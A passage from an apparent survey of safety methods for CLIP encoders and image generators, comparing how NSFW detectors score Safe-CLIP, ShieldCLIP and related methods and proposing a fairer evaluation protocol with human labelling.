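| Original | 24.1 | 44.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.6 | 25.1 |
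| SafeR-CLIP | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| SLD, strong | 5.4 | 13.6 |
| DES | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ShieldCLIP | 1.8 | 1.1 |

LlavaGuard flagged nearly twice as many of the original generator's images for these prompts as NudeNet and Q16 did, although it flagged fewer across I2P as a whole (24.8% against 38.1%). SafeR-CLIP looks about twice as unsafe as SLD when measured with NudeNet and Q16, but equally unsafe when measured with LlavaGuard. DES and ShieldCLIP swap places when the detector changes, but both remain far ahead of the other methods.

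Detectors can also make more errors on some groups of people than on others. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes. Two of them wrongly flagged significantly more pictures of women than of men, and the highest false-alarm rates were for art from before the twentieth century. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares how often another detector flags generated images of people of different genders and races. A higher rate for one group may arise because the generator draws that group with less clothing or because the detector is quicker to flag it. In the equation, a larger $u$ and a larger $f$ both raise $q$. Only human labels for each group can separate the two causes. The tests of Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP give no breakdown by gender or skin colour.

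*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures exposed skin instead of classifying images as safe or unsafe. It divides the area of exposed body skin by the area of the whole visible person, including face, hair and clothes. Facial skin doesn't count as exposed, because otherwise every portrait would score highly. A swimmer and a nude could still get similar scores, so the measure can reveal a difference in how much skin generated images of men and women show, but it can't establish that a picture is sexual.

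Human judges disagreed with the combined verdict of the detectors NudeNet and Q16 on 19% of the ViSUv2 images they checked. Of the images that the two detectors labelled unsafe, GPT-4 rated 85.1% harmful. But on images from MMA-Diffusion, a collection of attacks on image generators, the detectors flagged 75.4% and GPT-4 flagged none, so the detectors, GPT-4 or both must be badly wrong about those images.

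### Generated test images and reused detectors

In ViSU and NSFWCaps, every safe image is a real photograph and every unsafe image is AI-generated. An encoder could therefore do well in retrieval by avoiding pictures that look generated, even if it had learned nothing about harm. NewRealityXL generated the unsafe images in both datasets, so training on ViSU could also teach an encoder what the unsafe images in NSFWCaps look like.

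This shortcut can't explain all the improvement, because the NudeNet tests use real photographs for both the safe and unsafe images, and Safe-CLIP still cut unsafe results from 57.1% to 8.4%. But it could inflate the scores on generated images by an unknown amount. Adding harmless images from NewRealityXL to the pool would test for this. If an encoder ranked them as low as the unsafe ones, it would be responding to the generator's style. ViSUv2 already contains suitable images, since 39.3% of its generated images are labeled "safe".

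Using the same detectors to prepare data and to score models also hides the unsafe images that they miss. Yousaf and colleagues used NudeNet and Q16 to choose the images for NSFWCaps, so it contains few unsafe pictures of the kinds that both detectors miss. The problem is greater for ShieldCLIP, which trains on the detectors' labels. If the detectors miss 20 of every 100 unsafe training images, they will rate a generator that produces only pictures like those 20 as perfectly safe.

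The LlavaGuard results make such a complete failure unlikely. However, two of Q16's three creators also worked on LlavaGuard, so the two detectors are not fully independent and may share assumptions about what is harmful. Human judgement of a random sample would be a stronger check.

### The smallest fair comparison

Four tests would be enough to compare the main methods. Each should include the original model, safe-only fine-tuning and the released weights of every method. If researchers also retrain a method, they should report that version separately.

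| Test | What to keep the same | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Image safety | I2P's sexual prompts, random seeds and detector settings | NudeNet, Q16 and one detector not used in training, each separately |
| Image quality | TIFA, plus harmless prompts about swimmers, patients and statues | Correct details, and harmless images flagged |
| Retrieval | One pool of real unsafe photographs, similar harmless ones and harmless generated images | Unsafe and relevant top results, for both safe and unsafe queries |
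| Recognition | The eleven datasets and Food-101, with the same class captions | Zero-shot accuracy on each dataset, and a trained classifier on Flowers102 |

Testing methods aimed at all twenty categories would also require the other I2P prompts and a separate score for each category. Only the last two tests would work for encoders that don't work in an image generator, such as HySAC. Researchers can't freely share the pornographic photographs for the retrieval test, but they can publish digital fingerprints of the files so other groups can confirm they have the same ones.

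Human annotators should also label a random sample of each generator's images without knowing which model made them or how the detectors classified them. With 400 images per generator and a true unsafe rate of 5%, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether Safe-CLIP's true rate is closer to 2% or 16%, but not to separate DES from ShieldCLIP.
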